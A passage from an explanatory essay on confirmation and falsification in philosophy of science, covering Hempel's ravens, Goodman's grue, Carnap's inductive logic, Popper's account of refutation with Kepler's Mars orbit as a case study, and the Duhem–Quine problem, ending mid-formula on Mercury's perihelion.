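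Good divided the evidence into two parts. The bird is a crow, which counts against the law by a factor of about 10, because crows are ten times as common in World 2. It is also black, which counts for the law, but only by a factor of 1.001, because 1,000 of the 1,001 crows in World 2 are black. If the person had picked from the crows alone, only the colour would have counted as evidence, and a black crow would have slightly favoured the law.

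Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, answered that this did not refute his assumption. He had meant that the report "This is a crow and is black" confirms the law when considered by itself, and Good had added information about the two worlds. Good replied in 1968 with the example of an infinitely intelligent newborn baby that knows logic and English but nothing about the world. The baby thinks there are probably no crows, in which case "All crows are black" is true because nothing violates it. It also thinks that if there are crows, they may well come in several colours, so learning that there is a black crow makes it less confident that all crows are black.

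Fitelson and Hawthorne find Good's example of the baby unconvincing, because Good had no theory of what probabilities a mind without experience should have. They are more impressed by the philosopher Patrick Maher, who used probabilities of the kind Carnap proposed to show that a positive instance can fail to confirm a law even without any background knowledge. They add that most Bayesians now doubt that confirmation without background knowledge is possible. In any case, Hempel's reply protects Nicod's rule only for someone who knows nothing else. Scientists always have background knowledge, and they cannot tell whether an instance supports a law without considering how they found it and what the alternatives are.

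### Grue, and the limits of formal rules

Hempel's plan to judge confirmation by logical form ran into other difficulties. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)* (1945), he examined three principles that each look reasonable:

- An observation report confirms whatever it entails.
- Evidence that confirms a claim also confirms any stronger claim that entails it. For example, evidence for Kepler's laws of planetary motion also seems to support Newton's law of gravitation.
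- Evidence that confirms a claim also confirms whatever follows from it.

Two principles about confirmation together imply that every observation confirms every hypothesis. The first is that evidence for a claim also confirms any stronger claim that entails it. The second is that evidence for a claim also confirms whatever follows from it. The report "This is a raven" confirms itself, so by the first principle it confirms "This is a raven, and Hooke's law is true". By the second, it then confirms Hooke's law, which is about the stretching of springs. Hempel gave up the first principle, but probability theory does not support the second. Learning that this is a raven makes the combined claim more probable, because one of its two parts is now certain, but it does not change the probability of Hooke's law.

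Goodman described a deeper problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. A thing doesn't have to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. By Nicod's criterion, these emeralds support "All emeralds are grue" exactly as well as they support "All emeralds are green". But the two generalizations conflict over any emerald that nobody examines before 2100, which would be blue if the first is true and green if the second is. "All emeralds are grue" is absurd, but it has as many positive instances as "All emeralds are green" and no counterexamples.

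Whether a word's definition must mention a date depends on which words one starts with, which weakens the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date and "green" needs no such definition. Call a thing "bleen" if someone examines it before 2100 and it is blue, or nobody does and it is green. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen could define a green thing as one that is grue if someone examines it before 2100 and bleen otherwise, so to that person "green" is the word that mentions a date. Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011) concludes that the way people think and talk partly determines which generalizations they take their experience to support.

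"All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" have the same logical form, so a rule based only on form cannot favour one over the other. Under Bayes' rule, the evidence does not favour either one, because both imply that an emerald examined today is green. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, and examining emeralds leaves their odds unchanged. Anyone who favours the green hypothesis must have favoured it before seeing the evidence.

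Goodman's answer was that people should generalize with words that have a good record in past predictions, as "green" has and "grue" does not. The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued instead that instances can support a generalization only if it is about natural kinds, whose members really resemble each other. On this view, a white shoe would not support the claim that all ravens are black, since non-black things don't have much in common with each other, and neither do non-ravens. Fitelson and Hawthorne like that Quine treated the two paradoxes alike, but they object that Maher's counterexamples also work for natural kinds. Goodman's answer relies on the history of a language and Quine's on real similarities between things, so both go beyond logical form. Green emeralds may still be evidence that all emeralds are green, but Goodman's puzzle shows that counting positive instances cannot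 fully explain why.

### Carnap's inductive logic and the probability of laws

Carnap tried to measure numerically how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he assigned a starting probability to every possible complete description of a simple world and then calculated how observations change those probabilities.

Norton explains in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that if every complete description of a world starts with the same probability, past observations don't help predict new ones. For example, a world of three swans, each either white or black, has eight possible descriptions. After we see two white swans, only "white, white, white" and "white, white, black" remain. These are equally probable, so the third swan is as likely to be black as white.

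Carnap gave equal probability to each possible *number* of white swans, which for three swans is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and divided that probability equally among the descriptions with that number. "White, white, white" is the only description with three white swans, so it gets the whole 1/4. "White, white, black" shares its 1/4 with two other descriptions, so it gets 1/12. After two white swans, the odds that the third is white are 1/4 to 1/12, or 3 to 1.

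For larger numbers this gives the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had found in the eighteenth century. If all *n* swans observed so far are white, the probability that the next is white is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 100 white swans, it is 101/102, or about 0.99.

The probability that the next 100 are *all* white is much lower. It is the product 101/102 × 102/103 × … × 200/201, which cancels to 101/201, or about 0.50. For the next 10,000 it is 101/10,101, or about 0.01. For the next *m* swans it is 101/(101 + *m*), which falls toward zero as *m* grows. An unlimited law, which covers infinitely many swans, therefore has probability zero, even after a million white swans instead of 100.

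Carnap accepted this result. He thought that scientists do not need a law to hold in every case. An engineer who relies on a law of physics to build a bridge needs to know that the law will hold for this bridge, and perhaps for the others they build in their lifetime. The probability that the next instance will fit the law can be close to 1 even when the probability of the law is zero.

In an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper used the same result against the whole project, arguing that in an infinite universe every law has probability zero, whatever the evidence. He thought that if a scientist's confidence in a well-tested law is reasonable, it cannot be a probability. He also argued that scientists should not look for probable theories. "It will rain somewhere this year" is more probable than "It will rain here at noon tomorrow" because it rules out less, and scientists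 want theories that rule out a lot.

Popper's point about informative theories is sound, but his argument that a universal law has zero probability is weaker. He treated the instances of a law as independent, so that the law's probability is the product of infinitely many fractions. But this assumes that observing a hundred white swans gives us no evidence about the next one, as in Carnap's rejected first scheme. Popper could rightly reply that assuming a connection between instances also goes beyond logic.

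In the 1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka built systems in which laws can have probabilities above zero. He assigned starting probabilities to claims about which kinds of things exist. For example, either all swans are white, none is, or some are and some are not. Suppose that each possibility has a starting probability of 1/3, and that the rule of succession applies in the mixed case. A run of 100 white swans is then certain if all swans are white, impossible if none is, and has probability 1/101 in the mixed case. Observing such a run raises the odds that all swans are white from 1:2 to 101:1. Even if the law had started with a probability of only 0.01 and the mixed case with the remaining 0.99, the 100 swans would have raised the law's probability to about 0.505.

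Hintikka's systems show that someone who measures confirmation by probability can give a law a starting probability above zero, but not that the law *deserves* one. Norton makes this criticism of Carnap, who found that his first weighting blocked learning and chose another that allowed it. Both weightings are consistent with the probability calculus, so the conclusion that past swans are a guide to future ones comes from the choice of weighting. Hume's problem therefore returns as the problem of justifying a choice of starting probabilities. Most Bayesians today don't claim to derive these probabilities from logic. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, describes them as a particular scientist's levels of confidence, and the theory as mainly a guide to changing them as evidence comes in.

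### Popper's complaint that agreement is cheap

Popper also had an objection to positive instances that does not depend on the universe being infinite. In *Science*, the lecture that opens *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalled telling Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory, which explains behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Adler explained the case easily without having seen the child. Asked how he could be so sure, he answered, "Because of my thousandfold experience." Popper replied that with this new case, the experience had presumably become "thousand-and-one-fold".

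Popper suspected that the earlier thousand cases were no better than this one. Adler had interpreted each of them in the light of his theory and then counted it as further support. Each case confirmed only that it could be interpreted that way, and Popper thought any case could be. He gave the example of one man who tries to drown a child and another who tries to save one. Adler's theory fits both men as easily as Freud's does, since it can explain both acts by feelings of inferiority. One man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Admirers of Freud and Adler saw this ability to explain everything as the theories' great strength, but Popper came to see it as their weakness.

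Bayes' rule supports Popper's complaint here. If a theory fits the drowning and the rescue equally well, it gives no reason to expect one more than the other. A rescue is then as probable if the theory is true as if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand such cases leave the odds unchanged. The complaint therefore applies to positive instances that could not have turned out otherwise, such as Adler's cases or the shoe in the cupboard. It does not show that white swans are worthless as evidence, because "All swans are white" rules out a black one. Popper himself allowed agreeing evidence to count when it came from a serious attempt to refute the theory.

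A theory can also help produce the evidence that agrees with it. Popper asked how far an analyst's expectations influence what patients report. He quoted Freud, who granted that most of the dreams analysts use might come from their own suggestions to patients but denied that this made the results less reliable.

Popper's claim that no human behaviour could conflict with psychoanalysis is less clearly right. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued that Freud's theory of paranoia does rule out some cases. Freud traced paranoia to repressed homosexual desire, and so expected patients to imagine a persecutor of their own sex. In 1915 he published the case of a woman who believed that a man was persecuting her, which he presented as an apparent contradiction of his theory. After interviewing her again, he concluded that her original persecutor had been an older woman.

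## Refuting a theory by a counterexample

Popper and Grünbaum disagreed about Freud, but both assumed that observation can refute a theory only if the theory rules something out. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper explained what a theory has to rule out, how scientists establish that a forbidden event has occurred, and what replies the theory's defenders may make. His account is far more cautious than the slogan that one black swan refutes "All swans are white".

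### Four checks on a new theory

Popper distinguished four ways of checking a theory, and only the last requires observation.

1. Scientists compare the theory's consequences with one another to see whether it is consistent. Anything at all follows from a contradiction. Suppose a theory implies both that Mars moves in a circle and that it does not. The first claim implies "Either Mars moves in a circle or the Moon is made of cheese". Add the second, and it follows that the Moon is made of cheese.
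2. They examine its logical form, to see whether it makes a claim about the observable world. This excludes not only "It will rain or not rain" but also "Every event has a cause". Together with "A catastrophe is happening here", the second implies that this catastrophe has a cause, but no observation could contradict that.
3. They compare it with rival theories and ask whether it would be an advance if it survived testing. Popper preferred theories that rule out more. "All planets move in circles" rules out more than "All planets move in ellipses", because a circle is a special kind of ellipse.
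4. They derive predictions from the theory and some initial conditions, and compare these with the results of experiments. The best predictions to test are those that the currently accepted theory does not imply, and above all those that it contradicts.

If the predictions succeed, the theory has passed for the time being. If one fails, the theory or an initial condition is false.

Popper noticed that judging theories by their true consequences is a problem when a theory contradicts itself. Every statement follows from such a theory, so every true observation report would have to count in its favour. The negation of every report follows too, so testing the theory by looking for conflicts means that every observation refutes it.

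### What a theory rules out

Popper defined falsifiability in terms of basic statements, which report that a certain thing or event is at a certain place and time. Basic statements can be true or false. A theory is falsifiable if it contradicts some possible basic statements and permits others. Popper called the ones it contradicts its *potential falsifiers*. "There is a black swan on this pond at noon today" is a potential falsifier of "All swans are white", even if the pond is empty. Because the theory applies to every place and time, it also contradicts the same report about any other pond or hour. A theory with one potential falsifier therefore has infinitely many.

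A theory implies that its potential falsifiers are false, but not that the statements it permits are true. It could not consistently imply all of them, because many contradict each other. For example, "All swans are white" permits both "There is a white swan on this nest at noon" and "There is a duck on this nest at noon", which cannot both be true if the nest has room for only one bird.

Some reports are too simple to contradict a theory, whatever their content. A circle passes through any three points that do not lie on a line, so "All planets move in circles" permits any three positions of a planet. A fourth position can refute it. Five points are enough to fix an ellipse, so refuting "All planets move in ellipses" takes at least six. Popper used such numbers to compare theories. The fewer observations it takes to refute a theory, the more testable it is and the more information it gives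 about the world.

### Basic statements and the decision to accept them

A basic statement has the form "There is a so-and-so at this place and time", so "There is no swan here" is not a basic statement. Popper restricted basic statements this way because "All swans are white" does not by itself imply that there is a swan anywhere. It implies only "If there is a swan here, it is white", which is true of every place without swans. If such conditional statements counted as evidence, the emptiness of most of the universe would support "All swans are white" and "All swans are black" equally well. This is close to the difficulty Hempel found with ravens and shoes.

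A failed prediction yields a basic statement when its denial, "It is not white", is joined to the initial condition, "There is a swan here". The result is "There is a swan here that is not white". Popper also required that a basic statement describe an event that anyone suitably placed could observe. He left "observable" undefined, but said that one could replace it with talk of the position and movement of ordinary-sized bodies, such as a pointer on a dial.

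No experience proves a basic statement. Even "Here is a glass of water" goes beyond what the speaker sees, because calling something glass or water implies that it will behave as glass or water does. One could go on testing the statement without end, as with Carnap's sheet of white paper.

The German philosopher Jakob Friedrich Fries had described the resulting difficulty a century earlier. Someone who demands a justification for every statement must accept some statements without justification, go on justifying forever, or justify some statements by perception. Fries chose perception, but Popper objected that statements can be logically related only to other statements. Seeing a black swan may cause someone to accept a report that one exists, but it cannot justify the report any more than "thumping the table" could.

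In Popper's view, scientists decide to stop testing when they reach statements that are especially easy to test and on which different investigators are likely to agree. If they disagree, they go on testing. He admitted that such statements resemble dogmas, but thought them harmless because anyone can reopen the question. He thought the endless chain of possible tests was harmless too, since nobody is using it to prove anything. Neurath had also said that scientists may discard an observation report, but Popper objected that Neurath gave no rules for doing so, which would let anyone rescue any theory. Popper's rules require a person who rejects a report to put forward a contrary claim and explain how others can test it. They also require scientists to accept basic statements only in the course of testing a theory, rather than collect stray reports.

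He compared this with trial by jury. The jury answers a definite question of fact, and the law determines which question to ask. The court then combines the verdict with the law to reach a judgment, much as a scientist combines a basic statement with a theory. The verdict may be false, which is why a higher court can quash it. The jurors' convictions cause the verdict but do not justify it, since the same convictions can produce different verdicts under a simple-majority rule and a two-thirds rule. A judge, by contrast, has to give reasons, and others may challenge their logic.

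Popper also compared science to a building on piles in a swamp, writing that "Science does not rest upon solid bedrock." The builders stop driving the piles deeper when they are firm enough to carry the structure, even though they have not reached rock.

Popper's comparison with piles is easier to accept than his claim that experience only causes people to accept reports. If seeing a black bird gives no reason to believe "This bird is black", it is hard to explain why accepting that report is better than accepting "This bird is white". Popper could answer that the second report would soon fail further tests, but each of those tests also ends in a decision about which report to accept. A jury hears evidence, and most people would call that evidence a reason for the verdict. One can hold that perception gives a reason that falls short of proof and still keep the rest of Popper's account.

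### When a contrary report amounts to a refutation

A falsifiable theory is falsified only if scientists accept basic statements that contradict it, but Popper thought even this was not enough. A few stray reports should not overturn a theory, because an effect that nobody can reproduce has no significance for science. He required a *reproducible effect*, described by a modest general hypothesis that has itself passed tests. He called this a *falsifying hypothesis*.

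The falsifying hypothesis need not be a law of nature. Popper said that a family of white ravens in the New York zoo would be enough to refute "All ravens are black", since anyone can go and look. The British biologist J. H. Woodger asked him how often somebody must actually reproduce an effect. Popper answered that in some cases nobody has to. If the ravens have died by the time a visitor arrives, the visitor can question witnesses and examine documents, and then decide whether to accept the report.

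Testing the falsifying hypothesis requires accepting further reports, which seems to start another regress. Popper replied that the stricter rule applies only to reports that would overturn a well-tested theory, and the reports supporting the falsifying hypothesis need not be of that kind. This avoids the regress, but it means that refuting a theory always involves accepting some other hypothesis. To reject the law that all ravens are black, scientists must accept that the zoo has white ones, which they do because that claim has stood up to tests.

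Popper admitted that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced," so he did not hold the simple view, often ascribed to him, that one contrary observation refutes a theory. He added that anyone who insists on strict proof or strict disproof will never learn from experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also accepted that scientists often keep a theory until they have a better one, even when it conflicts with much of the evidence.

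### Four ways to save any theory

Popper found the strongest objection to his criterion in conventionalism, which he associated with the French thinkers Henri Poincaré and Pierre Duhem. As he described them, conventionalists regard the laws of physics as human inventions chosen for their simplicity. On this view no observation can refute the laws of mechanics, because physicists call a clock accurate only if its movements fit those laws. Popper thought the position was consistent and could not be refuted. He also granted that logic cannot show whether someone is treating a theory as a testable claim or as a set of definitions. The difference depends on what people do when observations conflict with the theory.

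He listed four things a defender can do, which he called *conventionalist stratagems*, and proposed a rule against each.

| Way of saving the theory | Example | Popper's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add an auxiliary hypothesis | An unknown force disturbed the planet | Accept it only if it makes the whole theory more testable, or at least no less |
| Change a definition | A metal that melts at the wrong temperature is not lead | Treat the result as a new theory and test it afresh |
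| Doubt the experimenter | The observer was careless or lying | Reject a repeatable experiment only because of a counter-experiment |
| Doubt the theoretician | Somebody cleverer will derive the result from the theory one day | Disregard derivations that nobody has produced |

None of these moves is always wrong. Popper thought physicists may rightly suspect the experimenter when they hear reports of occult phenomena. He also allowed people to attribute a single measurement that nobody can repeat to error, although this auxiliary hypothesis does not increase testability. But he forbade using such moves as a standing policy.

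The rule about auxiliary hypotheses matters most, because scientists add them constantly. A good one makes the theory rule out more. Popper's example was the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which holds that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same quantum state. It forbids, for instance, a lithium atom with all three of its electrons in the innermost shell, which has room for only two. The older quantum theory did not forbid this, so adding the principle made the theory easier to refute.

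### The Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction

Popper's example of a bad auxiliary hypothesis has fared less well. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the ether. In 1887 the American physicists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it. They split a beam of light, sent the two halves along arms at right angles, and compared them on their return. Let *L* be the length of each arm, *c* the speed of light and *v* the speed of the apparatus through the ether. The two travel times should then be:

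- along the motion: (2*L*/*c*) × 1/(1 − *v*²/*c*²)
- across the motion: (2*L*/*c*) × 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

If the Earth moves through the ether, light should take slightly longer to travel a given distance and back along the direction of motion than at right angles to it. Turning Michelson and Morley's apparatus should therefore have shifted the pattern its two beams made when they met, but they found no shift of the expected size. The Irish physicist George FitzGerald and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz independently proposed that bodies shrink in the direction of their motion through the ether by the factor √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. This would make the two travel times equal. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the contraction would shorten the Earth's diameter by about six centimetres.

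Popper claimed in 1934 that this hypothesis "had no falsifiable consequences" and merely restored agreement with the experiment. Grünbaum pointed out the mistake in 1959, and Popper conceded it in a note. The hypothesis can be tested with an apparatus whose arms differ in length. If they differ by *D*, the travel times differ by (2*D*/*c*) × 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) even with the contraction. This difference depends on *v*, so the interference pattern should drift as the Earth's speed through the ether changes during the year. The American physicists Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for this drift and reported in 1932 that there was none. Their result refuted the ether theory with the contraction as its only added assumption.

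Lorentz also had a theoretical reason to propose the contraction. He argued that if the forces holding a solid together change with motion through the ether as electric forces do, then a moving body should shrink by about this amount.

Popper then made the weaker claim that the contraction hypothesis is less testable than Einstein's special theory of relativity, and so may show that hypotheses can be ad hoc (made up for the occasion) to different degrees. That is a reasonable position, but it makes the rule against ad hoc hypotheses less useful in practice. In 1934 Popper judged that the contraction hypothesis had no testable consequences, two years after other people had published a test of one of its consequences. Applying the rule requires knowing what follows from a hypothesis, which can take decades to work out.

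### Kepler and the orbit of Mars

Popper's favourite example of a fruitful refutation was the work of the German astronomer Johannes Kepler on Mars. From 1601 to 1605 Kepler studied observations by the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, which were accurate to about two arcminutes. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, roughly the width of a pencil lead seen from eight feet away.

Kepler began with a model in the style of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, in which Mars moves in a circle and the Sun is off-centre. On the other side of the centre is a point called the *equant*, and a line from the equant to Mars turns through equal angles in equal times. The model passes the first two of Popper's checks. It is consistent, since a planet can follow such a path by moving faster near the Sun and slower far from it, and it is falsifiable, because it predicts where Mars will be at any time.

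On the third check, the comparison with rivals, Kepler's model was at first weaker than Ptolemy's. Ptolemy had put the centre of the circle exactly halfway along the line to the equant. Kepler thought this arbitrary and let the observations determine the position. According to Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026), his version has four adjustable quantities: the distances of the Sun and of the equant from the centre, the direction of the orbit's farthest point, and a time when Mars is there. Fixing them takes four observations, so only a fifth can contradict the model. Ptolemy's version has one fewer adjustable quantity and is therefore easier to refute.

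For the fourth check, Kepler had twelve observations of Mars in opposition, when the Earth lies between the Sun and Mars and the direction to Mars is the same from the Earth as from the Sun. He fitted the model to four of them by trial and error. *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"* (Kepler's Discovery) quotes his remark that he went through the procedure at least seventy times. The finished model gave the direction of Mars for all twelve observations to within about two arcminutes, which was as accurate as the data. Someone who judged theories by agreement alone might have accepted the model at this point, although it was false.

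Kepler then used Tycho's observations to calculate the distance of Mars from the Sun separately, and found that the model's distance was wrong. No choice of centre could have made both the directions and the distances correct. As Diagonal Argument explains, the directions are correct if the distances from the centre to the Sun and to the equant are in the ratio 5 to 3. The distances at Mars's nearest and farthest points are correct only if the centre is equally far from the Sun and the equant. The 5 to 3 model puts Mars about 2% too far from the Sun at its farthest point.

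So Kepler moved the centre back to Ptolemy's halfway position. This corrected the distances but made the directions wrong by as much as eight arcminutes, four times the error in Tycho's data. The misfit is largest about an eighth of an orbital period from the points nearest to and farthest from the Sun. There it is, in radians, roughly a quarter of the square of the orbit's eccentricity, which measures how far off-centre the Sun is. For Mars the eccentricity is 0.093, which gives about 7.5 arcminutes.

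Ptolemy claimed an accuracy of only ten arcminutes, so the model would have passed by his standards. Lyra (2020) calculates in *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law* that the equant model errs by less than two arcminutes for Venus, Jupiter and Saturn. If Kepler had worked on Jupiter, Tycho's data would not have refuted the model.

Kepler could have used several of the conventionalist stratagems. The easiest was to blame Tycho's observations. Tufts University's *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014) notes that he suspected Tycho of mishandling refraction, the bending of light by the atmosphere, and researched it himself while he was working on Mars. Popper described this kind of further testing of basic statements. Kepler then declared the observations sound, and wrote that the eight arcminutes had "led the way to the reformation of all of astronomy".

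The eight-arcminute misfit showed that the model was wrong, but not which of its assumptions was false. The model assumed both a circular orbit and an equant, and Kepler concluded that "one or the other or perhaps both are false". Both assumptions were in fact false. People often say that the misfit refuted the circular orbit, and Popper credited Kepler with falsifying the circle, while Lyra takes the misfit as the reason Kepler gave up the equant.

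A later test, which did not involve an equant, refuted the circular orbit. Kepler compared three distances of Mars from the Sun, calculated from observations, with the distances a perfect circle would require. Kepler's Discovery gives the figures in *Mars' Orbit is Not a Circle*, in units of a hundred-thousandth of the Earth's distance from the Sun.

| Distance on a circle | Distance from observations | Difference |
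|---|---|---|
| 166,605 | 166,225 | 380 |
| 163,883 | 163,100 | 783 |
| 148,539 | 147,750 | 789 |

In each case Mars was closer to the Sun than the circle allowed, by 0.2% to 0.5%. Kepler's notes show that he first suspected a mistake in his own calculations, and he gave up the circle only late in the work. His next claim fits Popper's description of a falsifying hypothesis. The orbit, he wrote, "comes in gradually on both sides" and meets the circle again at the point nearest the Sun. This describes a regular effect that others could check, but it does not yet identify the curve.

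Kepler failed several more times before he found the curve. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, records that under Kepler's rule for the planet's speed, a circle and a first attempt at an ellipse each missed by about eight arcminutes, one too high and the other too low. The ellipse Kepler finally adopted lies between them.

Popper thought Kepler owed his success partly to starting with the circle, because it was relatively easy to refute. He called the refutation Kepler's "first real success" and thought that with a more flexible hypothesis Kepler might have got no result at all. This seems right but incomplete, because Kepler was not guided by observation alone. *Kepler's Differential Equations* (2011) explains that he also argued, in chapter 39 of *Astronomia Nova* (1609), that a circular orbit was incompatible with his assumption that a force from the Sun moves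 the planets. *Astronomia Nova* reads like a record of guesses and refutations in the order they happened, but according to the Tufts notes, the historian James Voelkel found from the manuscripts that Kepler had reached his conclusions by a different route.

The refuted model with the 5 to 3 ratio still gave the direction of Mars accurately, and *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* reports that Kepler kept using it as a quick way to calculate directions until the end of his research.

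## Deciding which assumption is to blame when a prediction fails

Kepler's misfit of eight arcminutes refuted his model of Mars, but he could not tell from it whether the circle or the equant was at fault. Scientists face this difficulty almost every time a prediction fails, because they derive predictions from a theory together with auxiliary hypotheses. They may assume, for example, that a telescope is accurate or that no unknown planet is nearby. If T is the theory and A is the auxiliary hypothesis, the argument runs:

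- If T and A are both true, the prediction is true.
- The prediction is false.
- Therefore T and A are not both true.

If a theory T and an assumption A together imply a prediction that fails, at least one of them is false. T may be true and A false, A may be true and T false, or both may be false. With ten assumptions, there are 1,024 combinations of true and false, and the failure rules out only the one in which all ten are true.

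When a prediction from a theory T and an auxiliary assumption A fails, a scientist who concludes that T is false must also assume that A is true. But A is often a universal claim itself, such as a law about how glass bends light, and observation cannot verify it. If the scientist blames A instead, "A is false" seldom implies the observed result, so keeping T requires a replacement for A that does imply it when combined with T.

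### Duhem on experiments in physics

Duhem made this difficulty central to his account of physics. Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, dates Duhem's first statement of it to 1894, twelve years before his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906).

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a book extract, Duhem began with the physiologist Claude Bernard's advice that experimenters leave their theories outside the laboratory door. Duhem argued that a physiologist can nearly do this. Someone who believes that the front roots of the spinal nerves control movement can cut one, watch which movements disappear, and report the result without relying on that belief. A physicist cannot, because even reading a galvanometer (an instrument that detects electric current) relies on the theory of electricity. Duhem added that physiologists who use a thermometer also depend on physical theory,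 although they take it on trust from physicists.

Pierre Duhem's main example was an experiment on light. Newton had held that light consists of tiny projectiles, which water attracts as they approach it. On this theory light speeds up on entering water, and the amount it bends gives the ratio of the two speeds. The ratio is about 1.33, so light should travel a third faster in water than in air. The rival theory, that light is a wave in the ether, implies that it travels about a quarter slower in water. The French physicist François Arago saw that this difference could decide between the theories, and in 1850 Léon Foucault found a way to measure it. He used a rotating mirror to turn a difference in travel time into a difference in position between two spots of light, a colourless one from the beam through air and a greenish one from the beam through water. The position of the greenish spot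 showed that light was slower in water.

Arago thought that if light proved slower in water than in air, as Foucault later found, it could not be made of projectiles. Duhem argued that the experiment refuted only Newton's system of optics as a whole, which also included assumptions about how water acts on the projectiles. He thought physicists could have built a different projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had tried. In 1905, the year before Duhem's book appeared, Einstein proposed that light consists of separate packets of energy, though these do not obey Newton's laws.

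In another of Duhem's cases, a physicist had already found a different assumption to blame. The German physicist Otto Wiener tested a hypothesis about the direction in which polarized light vibrates. The hypothesis predicted light and dark bands on a photographic plate under certain conditions, but none formed. Wiener had also assumed, however, that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Poincaré showed that if it depends on the average potential energy instead, the result doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

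Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out which organ is diseased from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

Duhem also objected to the idea of a crucial experiment, one that refutes one of two theories and thereby proves the other. Even if Foucault had refuted beyond doubt the hypothesis that light consists of projectiles, light would not have to be a wave in the ether, because there might be a possibility nobody had considered. Maxwell later showed that light could be an electrical disturbance. Refuting one theory proves its rival only if the list of possible theories is complete, and physicists never know that it is.

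Duhem thought that logic permits physicists to go on repairing a theory after a prediction fails, but that at some point they recognize by good sense that further repairs are unreasonable. He gave no rule for finding that point.

### Neurath's "shaken" theories and Quine's wider claim

Neurath thought Popper had underestimated this difficulty. In his review of Popper's book, translated into Spanish as *Pseudorracionalismo de la falsación*, Neurath (1935) objected that Popper had taken neat systems of precise statements as his model of science. *Modus tollens* works well on such systems. Neurath said that real scientists work with something more like an encyclopedia, a large stock of statements, many of them vague and only some logically connected.

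Neurath proposed saying that a negative result "shakes" a theory rather than falsifies it. The result may weaken a scientist's confidence in the theory, but no rule automatically reduces that confidence to zero. Before giving up a theory, the scientist considers what it might still contribute. Neurath's example was the theory that electric charge comes in indivisible units. Physicists thought the evidence for this theory was so important that they did not regard it as badly shaken, even though many observations seemed to contradict it. Neurath called Popper's position "pseudorationalism", and suspected that it appeals to people who have made a difficult decision and want a logical deduction to justify their choice.

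Neurath overstated the disagreement, since Popper also denied that any disproof is conclusive. But Popper wanted scientists to agree on general rules for rejecting theories, and Neurath thought there were none. According to Ibarra (2002), in *Presentación de "Pseudorracionalismo de la falsación"*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos dismissed Neurath's argument for offering only chaos in place of Popper's rules. Koterski (2011), in *The Rise and Fall of Falsificationism in the Light of Neurath's Criticism*, takes the objections more seriously and asks whether any later version of Popper's doctrine could meet them. Neurath's description fits how scientists behave, but it does not specify how much a given result should count against a theory.

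Quine extended the problem beyond physics. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) attacks the sharp distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, and also reductionism, the belief that each meaningful statement can be translated into terms that refer to immediate experience. Quine thought reductionism survived in the assumption that observations can confirm or refute a statement taken by itself. In his view, our statements about the world face experience together. "Any statement can be held true come what may", he wrote, if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. Someone who believes that all swans are white could keep that belief after seeing a black one by pleading hallucination, or even by changing the laws of logic. He also thought that no statement is safe from revision. Some people had already proposed giving up the logical law that every statement is either true or false in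 order to simplify quantum mechanics.

Duhem and Quine made different claims, though philosophers often group them as the "Duhem–Quine thesis". Duhem was writing about groups of theories in physics, while Quine included mathematics and logic. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that such claims are either true but harmless or dramatic but false. Logic alone lets us keep any statement we like after a failed prediction, but that doesn't mean it is always reasonable to do so.

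### Neptune and Vulcan

It can be hard to know in advance which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. Uranus, for example, did not follow the path that astronomers calculated from Newton's theory and the pull of the known planets. As Duhem pointed out, comparing such a path with observations also depends on optics and on theories of gases and heat, which astronomers need to correct for their telescopes and the atmosphere. Some astronomers wondered whether the law of gravitation might fail at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the law and dropped the assumption that there was no other large planet. Each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. In September 1846 the German astronomer Johann Galle searched near the position Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune within a degree of it.

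Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this motion but leaves about 43 arcseconds (43/3600 of a degree) a century unexplained. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed an unseen body, this time a planet or a group of smaller objects inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer reported seeing such a planet cross the face of the Sun, and people called it Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it over the following decades, including during eclipses, but never found it.

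Others were willing to blame the theory. The American astronomer Asaph Hall noted in 1894 that Mercury's motion would come out right if gravity weakened with the 2.00000016th power of distance instead of the square, but more accurate work on the Moon's motion later ruled this out. In 1915 Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts for the missing arcseconds. In each orbit it adds an angle, in radians, of

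6π*GM* / (*a*(1 − *e*²)*c*²)

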